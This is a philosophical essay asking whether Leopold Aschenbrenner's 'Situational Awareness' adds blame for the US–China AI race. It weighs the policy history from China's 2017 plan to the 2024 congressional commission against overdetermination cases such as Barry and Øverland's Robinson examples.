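# Overdetermination and the blame for a single essay on the US–China AI race

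## The essay and the argument that it adds no blame

*Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* is an essay on the future of artificial intelligence that Leopold Aschenbrenner published online in June 2024. It runs to 165 pages and 50,000 words, according to Axios in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on its Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. He forecasts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, could plausibly arrive by 2027, with superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, following before the end of the decade. He argues that the United States has to get there before China does.

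Some readers blamed the essay for feeding an arms race. One reply is that the race was already under way, since politicians in both US parties talked about it and China had published a national AI plan in 2017. On this view, a single essay changed nothing, so its author bears no extra blame. The reply combines a historical claim with a moral one, and either could be false.

### What Aschenbrenner argued about China

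The chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, begins with military power and uses the Gulf War as its main example. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and ample time to dig in, but a US-led coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The war left 292 coalition dead and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of twenty or thirty years. He argues that superintelligent systems would do research so quickly that a century of military progress would fit into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's. He thinks such a lead could even defeat nuclear deterrence, because better sensors and swarms of tiny drones might find and disable an enemy's submarines and launchers before they fired.

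He then argues that China can compete, though he grants that in mid-2024 American companies were well ahead and the best Chinese models only matched the second tier of US labs. China would catch up by building more and by stealing. Chinese factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, a standard chip for training AI, and he estimates that Huawei's version was only two to three times worse for the money. In ten years China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. Chinese labs would lack the newest research methods, but Aschenbrenner thought spies could easily take those from American labs.

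Aschenbrenner cares who wins because a dictator with superintelligence could police the population with obedient robots and end the risk of a coup, so the regime might never fall. He admits that he does not know the Chinese leadership's intentions and that it might behave responsibly, but he is unwilling to rely on that.

Much of this is also an argument about safety. Aschenbrenner thinks a neck-and-neck race is the most dangerous situation. He expects an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems take over AI research and improve very fast, and he wants the leading country to be able to pause in the middle of it, perhaps for six months, to check that its systems are under control. A country could pause that long with a two-year lead but not with a two-month one. He calls the hope for an early safety treaty "fanciful", because either side could break it in secret and a few months'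 head start might be decisive. He wants a deal later, once the United States is clearly going to win. China would accept common safety rules and limits on proliferation in exchange for a promise of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits.

The essay's most practical demand is for tighter security. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner warns that AI companies guard their models and research secrets about as well as an ordinary start-up does, and that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. He asks for data centres cut off from outside networks, strict vetting of staff, and a rule that several people must approve any code before it runs. He accepts that this would slow American research, but argues that it is better to work at 90% of full speed and keep the lead than to lose all of it to theft. Someone who dislikes the idea of a race could still support most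 of these measures.

Public claims that the United States and China are in a contest over AI that one of them must win are race rhetoric, and the chapter on China is plainly an example. But Aschenbrenner presents much of it as prediction. In *The Project* he forecasts that the US government will take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028, much as it took charge of the atomic bomb, and he writes that "my main claim is not normative, but descriptive". The closing chapter, *Parting Thoughts*, is harder to read as prediction because it recommends an outlook he calls "AGI realism", which holds that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that the people involved must not bungle it. He rejects an indefinite pause in AI development. He also says he has almost certainly got important parts of the story wrong.

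### The charge

In November 2024 a US congressional commission proposed what Anna Tong of Reuters described as a Manhattan Project-style initiative to develop AI at or above human level. A user called Larks posted the story on the EA Forum the same day under its headline, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of effort into AI safety. The next morning a user called sapphire replied that an arms race was about the least safe approach possible, and added, "And we contributed to this." Sapphire wrote that many important people had read Aschenbrenner's report and that he had promoted it hard, but that the background work was older than his involvement.

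Sapphire meant that last remark to extend the guilt to the people who had laid the groundwork earlier, although it sounds like the start of a defence of Aschenbrenner. Others in Larks's thread objected. A user called akash agreed that the essay had probably been influential, but asked whether the community had made Aschenbrenner write the China chapter the way he did, and which earlier work had argued for an arms race. Habryka answered that Aschenbrenner probably would not have written the essay without the community and the mentors he found in it. Karthik Tadepalli pointed to the US export controls on advanced chips, which many people in AI policy had supported and which he thought were enough to set off an arms race on their own.

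Elsewhere in the discussion, a critic argued that the AI safety movement had always told people that superintelligence was near and immensely powerful, so it should not be surprised when some of them decided to build it first. Another participant asked about the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the movement had stayed silent. How would silence have led to anything better, given that the power of AI becomes obvious anyway as it arrives? They were arguing about years of warnings by many people, but the defence of a single essay starts from the same question.

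Other critics had already made a more theoretical complaint in 2024, that the essay helps construct the danger it describes. They drew on securitisation, a theory from international relations in which an issue becomes a matter of security when someone with standing declares it a threat to survival and the audience agrees. Measures that would normally be out of the question then look reasonable. Physical harm alone doesn't determine what counts as a security threat. If air pollution from a coal plant near a border kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country, nobody expects that country to bomb the plant, but a military response would be less surprising if a missile killed five. The critics held that Aschenbrenner casts the nation as the thing under threat and China as the source of the threat, when he could have cast superintelligence as a threat to everybody. If officials accept his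 version, joint restraint starts to look naive and each government has a reason to race, whether or not the other was racing before.

This is a serious objection to the claim that he was only describing, but a weaker one to the claim that he made no difference. Securitisation needs an audience that accepts the message, and the audience may already have accepted it from other people, or been about to. The critics partly conceded this, since they thought a national-security framing of superintelligence would be easier to get accepted because governments had long treated AI as a means to national supremacy.

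All of these accusations assume that the race is harmful, and plenty of people agree that it is. Niall Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes one AI race between a handful of companies and another between two superpowers, both "barely controlled" and limited only by money and physics. Supporters of the essay dispute the assumption, or at least the version of it that the accusations rely on. They can agree with Aschenbrenner that a close race would be terrible and still think the world is safer if America tries to pull clear than if it doesn't try. If they are right, there is no harm to be blamed for, but the defence below is meant to work even if they are wrong.

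### Making a difference, and deserving blame

Suppose a college lawn dies if more than fifty people a day walk across it, and two hundred do. Ben is one of them. If he had kept to the path, the other 199 would still have crossed and the grass would still have died.

An act makes a difference to an outcome if the outcome would have been different without it. Ben's walk made no difference to the death of the lawn. The death was also overdetermined, which means that it had more causes than it needed and would have happened even if any one of them had been absent. Ben's marginal blame for the walk is the blame he bears because he crossed the lawn, beyond what he would bear if he had stayed on the path. If Ben also talked the gardener out of putting up a fence last year, he may deserve a lot of blame for that, but it isn't part of his marginal blame for the walk because he would deserve it either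 way. Likewise, an author's marginal blame for a text excludes any blame the author would bear if the text had never appeared.

Causing a harm, acting wrongly and being blameworthy are different things. A woman who runs across the grass to reach a choking child adds to the wear but does nothing wrong. A visitor who crosses because a porter said it was allowed may break a good rule, but he has an excuse. Someone who sprays the lawn with water, believing it to be weedkiller, damages nothing but is still open to blame. So even if Aschenbrenner's critics showed that the essay helped to cause the race, they would still have to show that publishing it was wrong given what he could have known, and that he has no adequate excuse. And showing that the essay caused nothing would not be enough to clear him, unless every kind of blame depends on causing something.

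### The defence, line by line

Written out in full, the defence goes like this:

1. The race would have gone much the same without the essay.
2. An act that makes no difference to a harm carries no blame for that harm.
3. So Aschenbrenner bears no blame for the race.
4. Nothing else about publishing the essay deserves blame.
5. So publishing the essay adds no blame.

Lines 3 and 5 are conclusions, so the argument depends on lines 1, 2 and 4. Line 1 is a historical claim, and line 2 is a moral one, the no-difference principle, which would clear both Ben and Aschenbrenner of blame.

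People who use the defence in conversation tend to leave out line 4, and without it the argument stops at line 3. An author can be at fault for, say, carelessness with evidence or bad motives even when the text affects no one. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, noted that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund built on the essay's thesis. The fund doesn't prove bad faith, since people often invest in what they sincerely believe, but a critic could bring it up under line 4, though not under line 1.

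There is also a gap between lines 1 and 2. The wording in line 1 is "much the same", but line 2 covers only acts that make no difference. Suppose the race would have happened anyway, but the essay brought it forward by six months or made it a little more hostile. Then the essay made the race worse, and line 2 doesn't rule out blame for that. A defender can close the gap by claiming that the race would have been exactly as fast and as hostile without the essay, but that is much harder to believe. Or they can say that the difference was too small to matter, which is a new moral claim and needs its own argument.

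Aschenbrenner's own version of the inevitability claim has this problem. In *The Project* he says that a government AGI programme is coming in any case, and that the question is "not if but when". He then says that earlier seems better, because officials will need a couple of years to improve security and set up a competent organisation. So by his own account the timing was still open. If the essay brought the date forward at all, it achieved some of what he hoped for, and line 1 is true only in a loose sense.

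Aschenbrenner's picture of China also complicates line 1. The introduction to his essay says that the AGI race has begun, but *Lock Down the Labs* says that the Chinese leadership probably had not yet grasped the importance of AGI and was not yet making its most extreme efforts to steal it. The race he described was mostly still to come on the Chinese side, which weakens the simple reply that everything was already under way. A better reply is that he expected China to wake up when it saw the technology improve, as AI began to automate software work and revenues exploded. If that forecast was sound, the later Chinese effort had a sufficient cause independent of his writing.

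Defenders who rely on line 1 will also have trouble crediting the essay with good effects. Suppose the race would have gone the same way without the essay. If improvements in laboratory security or in Washington's attention to the subject were part of the same course of events, they would probably have come without it too. An essay could in principle improve security without changing the speed or hostility of the race, but someone would have to show that this one did.

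How far line 1 holds depends on the record, and even brief accounts of it contain evidence on both sides. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study based on interviews with more than 100 specialists, reports that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years, and that the idea "hit the mainstream" when Aschenbrenner published. The earlier discussion makes it likelier that somebody else would soon have brought the idea to a wide audience, but it doesn't establish how soon, or whether that person would have framed it as a race with China.

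## What was in place before the essay and what followed it

"The race" can mean a general contest over AI, in which the United States and China compete for chips, customers, military uses and prestige, or a contest to reach AGI first, in the belief that whoever does will stay ahead for good. The historical record is different for each, and a country can be deep in the general contest without having entered the one for AGI. The popular version of the defence relies on China's 2017 plan and on talk in both US parties, but these are mostly evidence about the general contest.

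### China's plan of July 2017

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) made it available in English less than two weeks later. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. By 2030, its core AI industry was also to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan, and related industries more than 10 trillion.

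China's 2017 AI plan uses competitive language throughout. It calls AI "a new focus of international competition", seeks a "first-mover advantage" for China, and asks for closer ties between civilian researchers and the armed forces. It also presents all this as catching up. It says developed countries already treat AI as a major strategy for competitiveness and security, while China lacks original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. An American official who read the plan in 2017 had good reason to conclude that China meant to compete.

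But although the plan is good evidence that China was already competing in AI, it offers hardly any evidence that China was racing to AGI. It never uses the term or describes such a race. The closest passage is about "hybrid" intelligence, in which people and machines work together, and sets a goal of learning and reflection that "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". Hybrid intelligence is one of many research topics in the plan, along with swarm intelligence and quantum computing. Long sections cover courts, elderly care, fisheries, traffic and household appliances, and others cover ethical codes, safety assessments and a Chinese role in global governance.

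### Seven years of race talk

Americans reacted quickly to the plan. According to *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020), some saw it as the start of a new period of technological competition, and several groups had since tried to measure who was ahead. The fullest account of what came next is a 2026 history by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, who traced how technology companies used the idea of a race with China to press for the policies they wanted. One of the co-authors told much of the story in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer.

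In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified before the Senate after a scandal over the misuse of users' data. He warned that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. The argument suited a company facing regulation, and Transformer gives many later examples of it. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) traces the phrase "AI cold war" to a Wired article of October 2018, which described talk of an AI arms race as having been "pervasive in the US media" by midsummer. Five months after that article, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a comparison of ethical guidelines, treated the race as long established in practice.

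The government's role grew too. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, warned that America's technological predominance was "under threat". It asked for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) quotes the warning and adds that such views could themselves be a risk if they fed the sense of an arms race, so the complaint about race rhetoric also predates Aschenbrenner's essay. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out and twenty months before Aschenbrenner published, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Pentagon's annual request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8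 billion in 2024.

Votes in Congress show how far the parties agreed, though more about China than about AI. In July 2022 the Senate passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which set aside about $52 billion for American chipmaking and research. The vote was 64 to 33, with 17 Republicans in favour. The House passed it by 243 to 187, with only 24 Republicans in favour. In January 2023 the House voted 365 to 65 to create a select committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and 146 Democrats joined the Republican majority. The committee vote is much better evidence of agreement between the parties, but it has less to do with AI.

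Some of the quotations that seem to prove the point came too late to be evidence for it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) pairs Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who said that America has to beat China in the AI race, with Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who said "we want to win against China". Both spoke at a hearing in May 2025, almost a year after the essay. Private remarks by Biden's officials are more useful. In January 2025 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that every background conversation with the president's senior staff had come back to China, and that the staff calculated every move to keep China from winning in AI. The reporters gave this as the reason for the chip controls, the first of which came well before the essay.

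Writing may still influence governments. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* examines the idea that computing power is a chokepoint, which lay behind the chip controls. The idea first became popular among people working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, and early papers by the philosopher Nick Bostrom were an indirect source of some of it. If that is right, a few obscure papers contributed to one of the most important US policies towards China. A defender of Aschenbrenner therefore has to argue that his essay came too late or repeated what officials were already hearing, rather than that texts never change policy.

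### Talk of AGI before June 2024

In 2017, the same year as China's plan, OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could keep up. The New Yorker reported the episode, and Transformer retells it. One official later concluded that the story "was just being used as a sales pitch". The pitch doesn't seem to have worked, but it combined AGI, China and the Manhattan Project seven years before the essay.

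The idea that the first to reach superintelligence might dominate the world is older still. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites both Aschenbrenner and Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for it.

According to Transformer, key members of the Biden administration began to worry about AGI after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The beliefs that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got it first would hold a lasting advantage spread through Washington policy circles. Combined with the older story about China, these beliefs gave the United States a reason to do everything it could to stop China from getting AGI first. The article names two research organisations, the RAND Corporation and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, among those that seem to have shaped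 this thinking. Both had received money from the foundation Open Philanthropy, which is also Transformer's main funder, so the publication had no obvious motive to exaggerate.

This would help the defence a great deal, because it would mean that many officials already held the essay's main beliefs when it came out. But some of the evidence is later than Aschenbrenner's essay. For what officials privately thought, the article relies on the Axios report of January 2025. One of its main examples of the beliefs in print is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The chip controls of 2022 don't settle the matter either. According to Transformer, worries about AGI were part of the motive for restricting chips, while He and Heeks describe such controls as a response to Chinese cyber operations and military capabilities.

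There is even less on the Chinese side. Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of China's AI strategy, never mentions AGI, and that the government has made no concerted move to centralise the country's computing power, as a serious state effort would require. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, say they want to build AGI, but their budgets are much smaller. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion from funding rounds and its stock-market listing, whereas Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) goes further and calls the US–China race largely a fiction, since hardly anyone outside the West promotes the strong version of it and the companies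 racing to AGI are mostly American.

These facts are a problem for both the essay's defenders and its critics. If China still hadn't joined an AGI race two years after June 2024, it is hard to argue that the two countries were already racing then, or that the essay provoked China into racing. The remaining question is whether officials in Washington came to believe they were in an AGI race, and whether the essay contributed to that belief.

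### What the essay repeated and what it made prominent

Little in the essay was new to the people Aschenbrenner had worked with. Within weeks of its publication, Axios called it a synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, quotes a specialist in AI governance who thought Aschenbrenner had taken "common wisdom inside frontier AI labs" and packaged it very well. A former OpenAI employee remembered him previewing some of the essay's themes in a talk to the whole company.

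An unoriginal essay can still have influence, though the essay's defenders sometimes argue as if it couldn't. Ideas that are common wisdom inside a handful of companies can be new to a senator. The essay's case for a race rests mainly on three ideas, and some of them were more widely known than others before June 2024.

The near date for AGI is the clearest example of an idea that the essay made more prominent. Aschenbrenner argued for 2027 from trend lines that outsiders could follow, and outsiders began to argue about the year. In August 2024, Kannegieter (2024) questioned the assumptions behind it in a Lawfare article, *AI Timelines and National Security*. Aschenbrenner spoke at Stanford at the end of September, and the abstract in the announcement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), opens with the claim that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible".

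The idea of a decisive advantage already had an audience through Bostrom's book and, if Transformer's dates are right, the think tanks. Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War made the idea more vivid, but it would be hard to show that this mattered.

Of the essay's ideas, a state-led project had probably spread the least beforehand. In 2017 Altman sought government money for his own organisation. Judging by the recommendations that Transformer lists, Schmidt's commission wanted bigger budgets, closer ties with AI companies and tighter export controls. *America's Superintelligence Project* reports that the idea of a national programme to build AGI had stayed largely within Silicon Valley before the essay. If the essay changed anything, the change most likely concerned this idea.

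Evidence that people in government read the essay is plentiful but vague. Goldman reports that policymakers and national security officials eagerly passed it around, but she names none of them. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, told her his first thought was "Oh man, another one", but after reading it he expected some general or security official to decide that it required action. Aaronson was well informed, but his prediction is little evidence of what any official did. By October 2025 Aschenbrenner was also holding private discussions with policymakers. Influence through private reading and conversation may leave no citations, so their absence is weaker evidence against the essay's influence than it would be for an academic paper.

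Another former OpenAI researcher told Goldman that Aschenbrenner's gift was for timing, and that his story about beating China suited the mood of the moment. This somewhat weakens the case for blaming the essay, since that mood already existed. But the essay could still have strengthened it.

### The commission's Manhattan Project

On 25 September 2024 Ivanka Trump, whose father was then running for president, shared the essay on social media. Her post is good evidence that the essay had reached the family of a future president, but it doesn't show that he read the essay or did anything differently because of it. *Panda vs. Eagle*, a reply to Aschenbrenner written just after her post, says that the essay had taken the "AI policy bubble" by storm, and argues that cooperation with China would serve American interests better.

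Less than eight weeks later, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, the proposal that upset readers of the EA Forum. It was the top recommendation in the commission's annual report (The Washington Times, 2024). In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (USCC, 2024), a chapter of that report, the commissioners asked Congress to let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted AI projects to have a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest priority, which puts an order ahead of others in a supplier's queue.

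The commission's report closely resembles the essay. Both name AGI, invoke the Manhattan Project and say that the United States must reach AGI before China. *America's Superintelligence Project* cites the report, Ivanka Trump's post and the essay together on a single page, and a reader could easily assume that each led to the next. The order of events shows little by itself, because many other things also happened before November 2024. The resemblance is somewhat better evidence of influence, but the comparison with the Manhattan Project was common in Silicon Valley, where a commissioner could have picked it up without reading the essay. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, was a senior adviser to the head of Palantir, a software company with large defence contracts.

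The commission's inquiry was also under way four months before the essay, with at least one of its leading voices already involved. By its own account, the chapter draws on a hearing in February 2024, consultations with experts, and open-source research. Helberg gave an opening statement at that hearing, according to the transcript, USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). In November he justified the proposal to Martina and Tong (2024) of Reuters by saying that "China is racing towards AGI". The idea of an AGI programme may not have been in place by the time of the hearing. The chapter's key findings on AI cover chips, cloud computing, models and data, and describe China as having "mixed success". None of them mentions AGI or leads naturally to a crash programme to build it, which suggests that the proposal originated outside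 the staff's research.

The closest thing to first-hand testimony supports the same conclusion. Michael Kuiken, another commissioner, told Axios (2025) about when he "put this idea on the table". He had urged his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it had pulled ahead. He also pointed out that the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project had both worked through contracts with industry. Kuiken didn't mention the essay in the published interview, but the interview was short and edited, and none of the printed questions was about where he got the idea.

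Testimony from Kuiken that he had or hadn't read Aschenbrenner before making the proposal would be stronger evidence than everything else here. A citation in the report would be the next strongest, though people often cite a text to support a view they already hold. Without either, the evidence supports saying only that the essay plausibly contributed to the proposal, perhaps by making a Manhattan Project for AGI sound less eccentric. In the thread that Larks started, akash thought the essay's influence was likely but offered no evidence of it beyond the report itself.

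### The Trump administration's version

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that impressed many Americans. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI the same day, and David Sacks, his adviser on AI, said that R1 proved how competitive the race was. Race rhetoric would surely have grown louder that month even if Aschenbrenner had not written his essay. In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens with the claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai complained that this line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. This is a fairly concrete example of how race rhetoric could do harm, and the rhetoric in this case came from the White House.

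The Action Plan is a useful test of the essay's influence because Aschenbrenner and the administration saw the race differently. He had argued that AGI was near and that Washington would have to treat it as a matter of national security. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction" that events had proved wrong. Sacks took winning to mean that the world runs on American technology, and preferred that Chinese AI systems run on American chips so that China would have less reason to develop its own. The plan aims for wide adoption of American products, less regulation and faster building. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds that commercial deals and looser export controls went against the security response Aschenbrenner had expected. The administration mostly followed the general enthusiasm for beating China where it conflicted with his ideas.

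The essay might still have had some influence by adding to the enthusiasm, even if readers ignored its finer points, as happens with a lot of policy writing. But officials who took their picture of the race from Aschenbrenner would be unlikely to dismiss the essay's central forecast.

More recent events are little help in judging the essay's influence. In September 2026 Trump was still writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues note. Earlier that year the two governments had been considering official talks on AI, and after a summit that September the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Aschenbrenner wanted a deal with China only once America was clearly going to win. Someone who thinks he was influential could read the talks as the start of that deal, while someone who thinks he wasn't could read them as a rejection of his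 advice to wait.

### How far the first premise holds

Race rhetoric in general was probably overdetermined. By June 2024, American companies had been warning about China for six years and had profited from the warnings, and the government had already acted on similar fears. The later rhetoric also had new causes, most obviously DeepSeek. It is hard to find any law, budget or speech about beating China in AI that probably would not have existed without the essay. The essay may have changed the tone in places, but nobody has shown that it did.

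The AGI race is less clear. Someone would almost certainly have brought the argument to Washington before long. Amodei's essay, which proposed that a group of allied countries build powerful AI quickly while restricting their rivals' chips, came out only four months after Aschenbrenner's, and he credited the strategy to a draft from RAND. But without Aschenbrenner's essay the argument might have arrived later, and Amodei proposed an alliance, which is quite different from a Manhattan Project. The idea of a national AGI programme went from private talk in Silicon Valley to the top of a report to Congress within about six months of Aschenbrenner's widely read essay predicting one. That could be a coincidence, or the essay and the report could have drawn on the same conversations. The essay could also have brought the proposal forward by a year, or given it a form it wouldn't otherwise have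 had.

So a defender who wants line 1 to cover the AGI race has to count differences of that size as "much the same" or find better evidence. A draft of the commission's recommendation from before June 2024 would greatly strengthen the defence, and a note from Kuiken to his colleagues with the essay attached would weaken it about as much.

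## The ways an outcome can be overdetermined

If the general contest over AI would have gone ahead without Aschenbrenner's essay, it was overdetermined, but the essay could still have been related to it in different ways. It could have been one of the causes, a would-be cause that something else pre-empted, or an addition to something already done, and people judge these very differently. In *Doing Wrong with Others*, Baum (2025) likewise distinguishes overdetermination, pre-emption and effects too small to notice when he explains how a group can do harm that no member could have reduced by acting differently on their own.

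A story in *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, by the philosophers Barry and Øverland, shows most of the differences. Robinson lives on a small island in a lake. Tom digs up his garden to get at some valuables and shovels the waste into the lake. Fifty other people also shovel in waste from their gardens. The water rises over the island and Robinson drowns.

In the version called Robinson I, the lake covers the island only if all 51 loads are added. Tom's load would have been harmless by itself, but Robinson would have lived if Tom had kept it at home. Each of the 51 people made a difference, so the death is not overdetermined. The essay would be in the same position as Tom's load if the race had depended on every contribution to it. Hardly anyone thinks this of the race in general, after years of warnings from companies and two rounds of government action. It is more plausible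 for a single recommendation by a small commission, because a few doubtful members might have been enough to block it.

### Two assassins

Suppose two assassins shoot a man at the same moment, neither shot interferes with the other, and either alone would have killed him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) reports that David Lewis, who developed the best-known theory of causation based on difference-making, thought people had no clear judgement about what causes what in such cases. It would still be strange if each assassin could go free by arguing that the other's shot would have killed the man anyway.

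The essay would fit this pattern only if it had been enough to set off the race by itself, and something else had been enough at the same time. That seems unlikely, because a race between two countries also takes money, chips, companies and a rival, and an essay can't supply those.

This kind of overdetermination fits the persuasion of one person better. An influential official might have read the essay and an alarming briefing on Chinese AI in the same week, when either alone would have persuaded them. If that happened, the essay was as much a cause of the official's change of mind as the briefing was. But the critics would still have to show how one person's change of mind contributed to the race.

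### A surplus

In Robinson II, 40 loads would be enough to cover the island, and 51 people shovel. Robinson would drown even if Tom, or any other one of them, stayed at home. Ben was in the same position when he crossed the dying lawn. Unlike each of the assassins, neither Tom nor Ben does enough to cause the harm alone. *Individual contributions to collective harm* (2019), a reply to Barry and Øverland, points out that writers on causation usually keep the word "overdetermined" for cases like the assassins', where each cause is sufficient alone. The looser use, which also covers Tom, suits arguments about the essay better.

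The claim that the race was already bipartisan most naturally describes a surplus. Politicians and company bosses had been arguing for years that the US should beat China, and the essay was one more contribution. This reading assumes that race rhetoric causes the harm once it reaches some threshold, and that the other contributions were enough to reach it.

There may not have been a threshold. *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, a 1975 paper cited here in its Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), contrasts elections with power shortages. If one candidate has 1,000 votes, the other loses with 999 and wins with 1,001, and any votes beyond that are surplus. A power shortage has no such threshold. If one household leaves a heater on when everyone has been asked to save electricity, the whole community may lose power for an extra hundredth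 of a second. Nobody would notice, but every heater makes the blackout a little longer, so no contribution to this kind of harm is surplus.

A race between countries has parts of both kinds. A bill passes or fails, and a commission adopts a proposal or doesn't, so once a vote is safe, another speech in favour doesn't change the result. Suspicion between governments is more like the blackout, because it can always get worse. The speech that wasn't needed for the vote may still make someone in Beijing slightly more worried. So the surplus defence is much stronger for particular decisions than for the general mood.

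Glover also describes "spirals", in which the number of people who do something affects how many do it next. When fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls, and then even fewer buy it. Race rhetoric could easily work this way. Officials repeat what they hear often, other officials hear them, and the other country answers in kind. An essay that wasn't needed for one decision might then help bring about a later one. But Glover admits that it is usually impossible to say where a spiral begins or how fast it will grow, so a critic who relies on one makes a claim nearly as hard to check as the defender's.

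### Pre-emption

In one version of a case that Barry and Øverland discuss, two men throw rocks at a shop window. A video shows that the first rock broke the window and the second flew through the gap a moment later without touching any glass. If the first man had stayed at home, the second man's rock would have broken the window. Neither man made a difference to whether the window broke, but only the first man broke it.

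The essay could have been the actual cause or one that came too late to matter. Perhaps it convinced people in Washington that they were in a race to AGI, and something else would have convinced them soon afterwards if it hadn't. DeepSeek's R1, which came out seven months later, might have done it. Or perhaps officials had already accepted the idea from think tanks after ChatGPT appeared, and the essay had no further effect. "It would have happened anyway" is true in both cases, but a defender of the essay should much prefer the second, because in the first the essay still did the damage.

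Evidence about who persuaded whom, and when, would settle the question. Transformer's account of the growing worry about AGI among Biden's officials makes the essay look more like the second rock in their case. The commission is harder to place, because its proposal could have come from the essay or from the earlier talk in Silicon Valley.

Sometimes the back-up cause never acts because another cause acts first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two shooters who agree that one of them will kill a dictator. Both take aim, but the second holds fire when he sees the first pull the trigger. Similarly, an author with a half-finished essay on AGI and China might have put it away in June 2024 because Aschenbrenner had published first. Such a draft would help the defence show that the argument would have appeared anyway, but it would also count against any suggestion that Aschenbrenner's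 essay came second.

### An act that comes too late

In Robinson III, Tom starts shovelling only after the others have finished, when the island is under water and Robinson is dead, so his load plays no part in the drowning. Barry and Øverland see hardly any reason for him not to tip it in, unless doing so has some other bad effect or is disrespectful. If anyone owes Robinson's relatives compensation, it is the people who shovelled earlier.

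In Robinson II, they think Tom does have a moral reason to keep his waste out of the lake, though a weaker one than in Robinson I. So it matters which of the two cases a defender has in mind. "It was already bipartisan" can mean either that so many people were pushing for the race that one more wasn't needed (surplus), or that the matter was settled before Aschenbrenner wrote (lateness). People easily confuse the two because the same quotations from senators seem to support both.

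Lateness is the better excuse, but it applies to fewer things. It clearly clears the essay of blame for whatever was complete by June 2024, such as China's 2017 plan, the first chip controls and the vote to set up the House committee. But the race, unlike a drowning, is still going on, and people can make it faster or more bitter. The fact that it was already under way doesn't excuse making it worse, just as someone who pours in more water when the islanders are knee-deep can't excuse this by saying the flood had already started.

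A defender of Aschenbrenner's essay could answer that after some date, perhaps, both governments were so committed to a race that no essay could have stopped them. That may well be right, in which case his silence wouldn't have prevented a race. But his essay may still have made the race worse.

### How finely to describe the race

Whether an act was surplus depends on how precisely the outcome is described. "Robinson drowns" leaves out when and how he drowns. Barry and Øverland add those details to Robinson II. If people at the same distance from the island tip in their waste one after another, the first 40 flood it and the last 11 come too late, so only the first 40 contributed to this particular drowning. If all 51 tip it in at the same moment, the island floods once 40/51 of each person's load is in, or about 78%, so everybody contributed. Either way, none of the contributions was surplus.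 Barry and Øverland suspect that no outcome may be overdetermined once it is described in enough detail.

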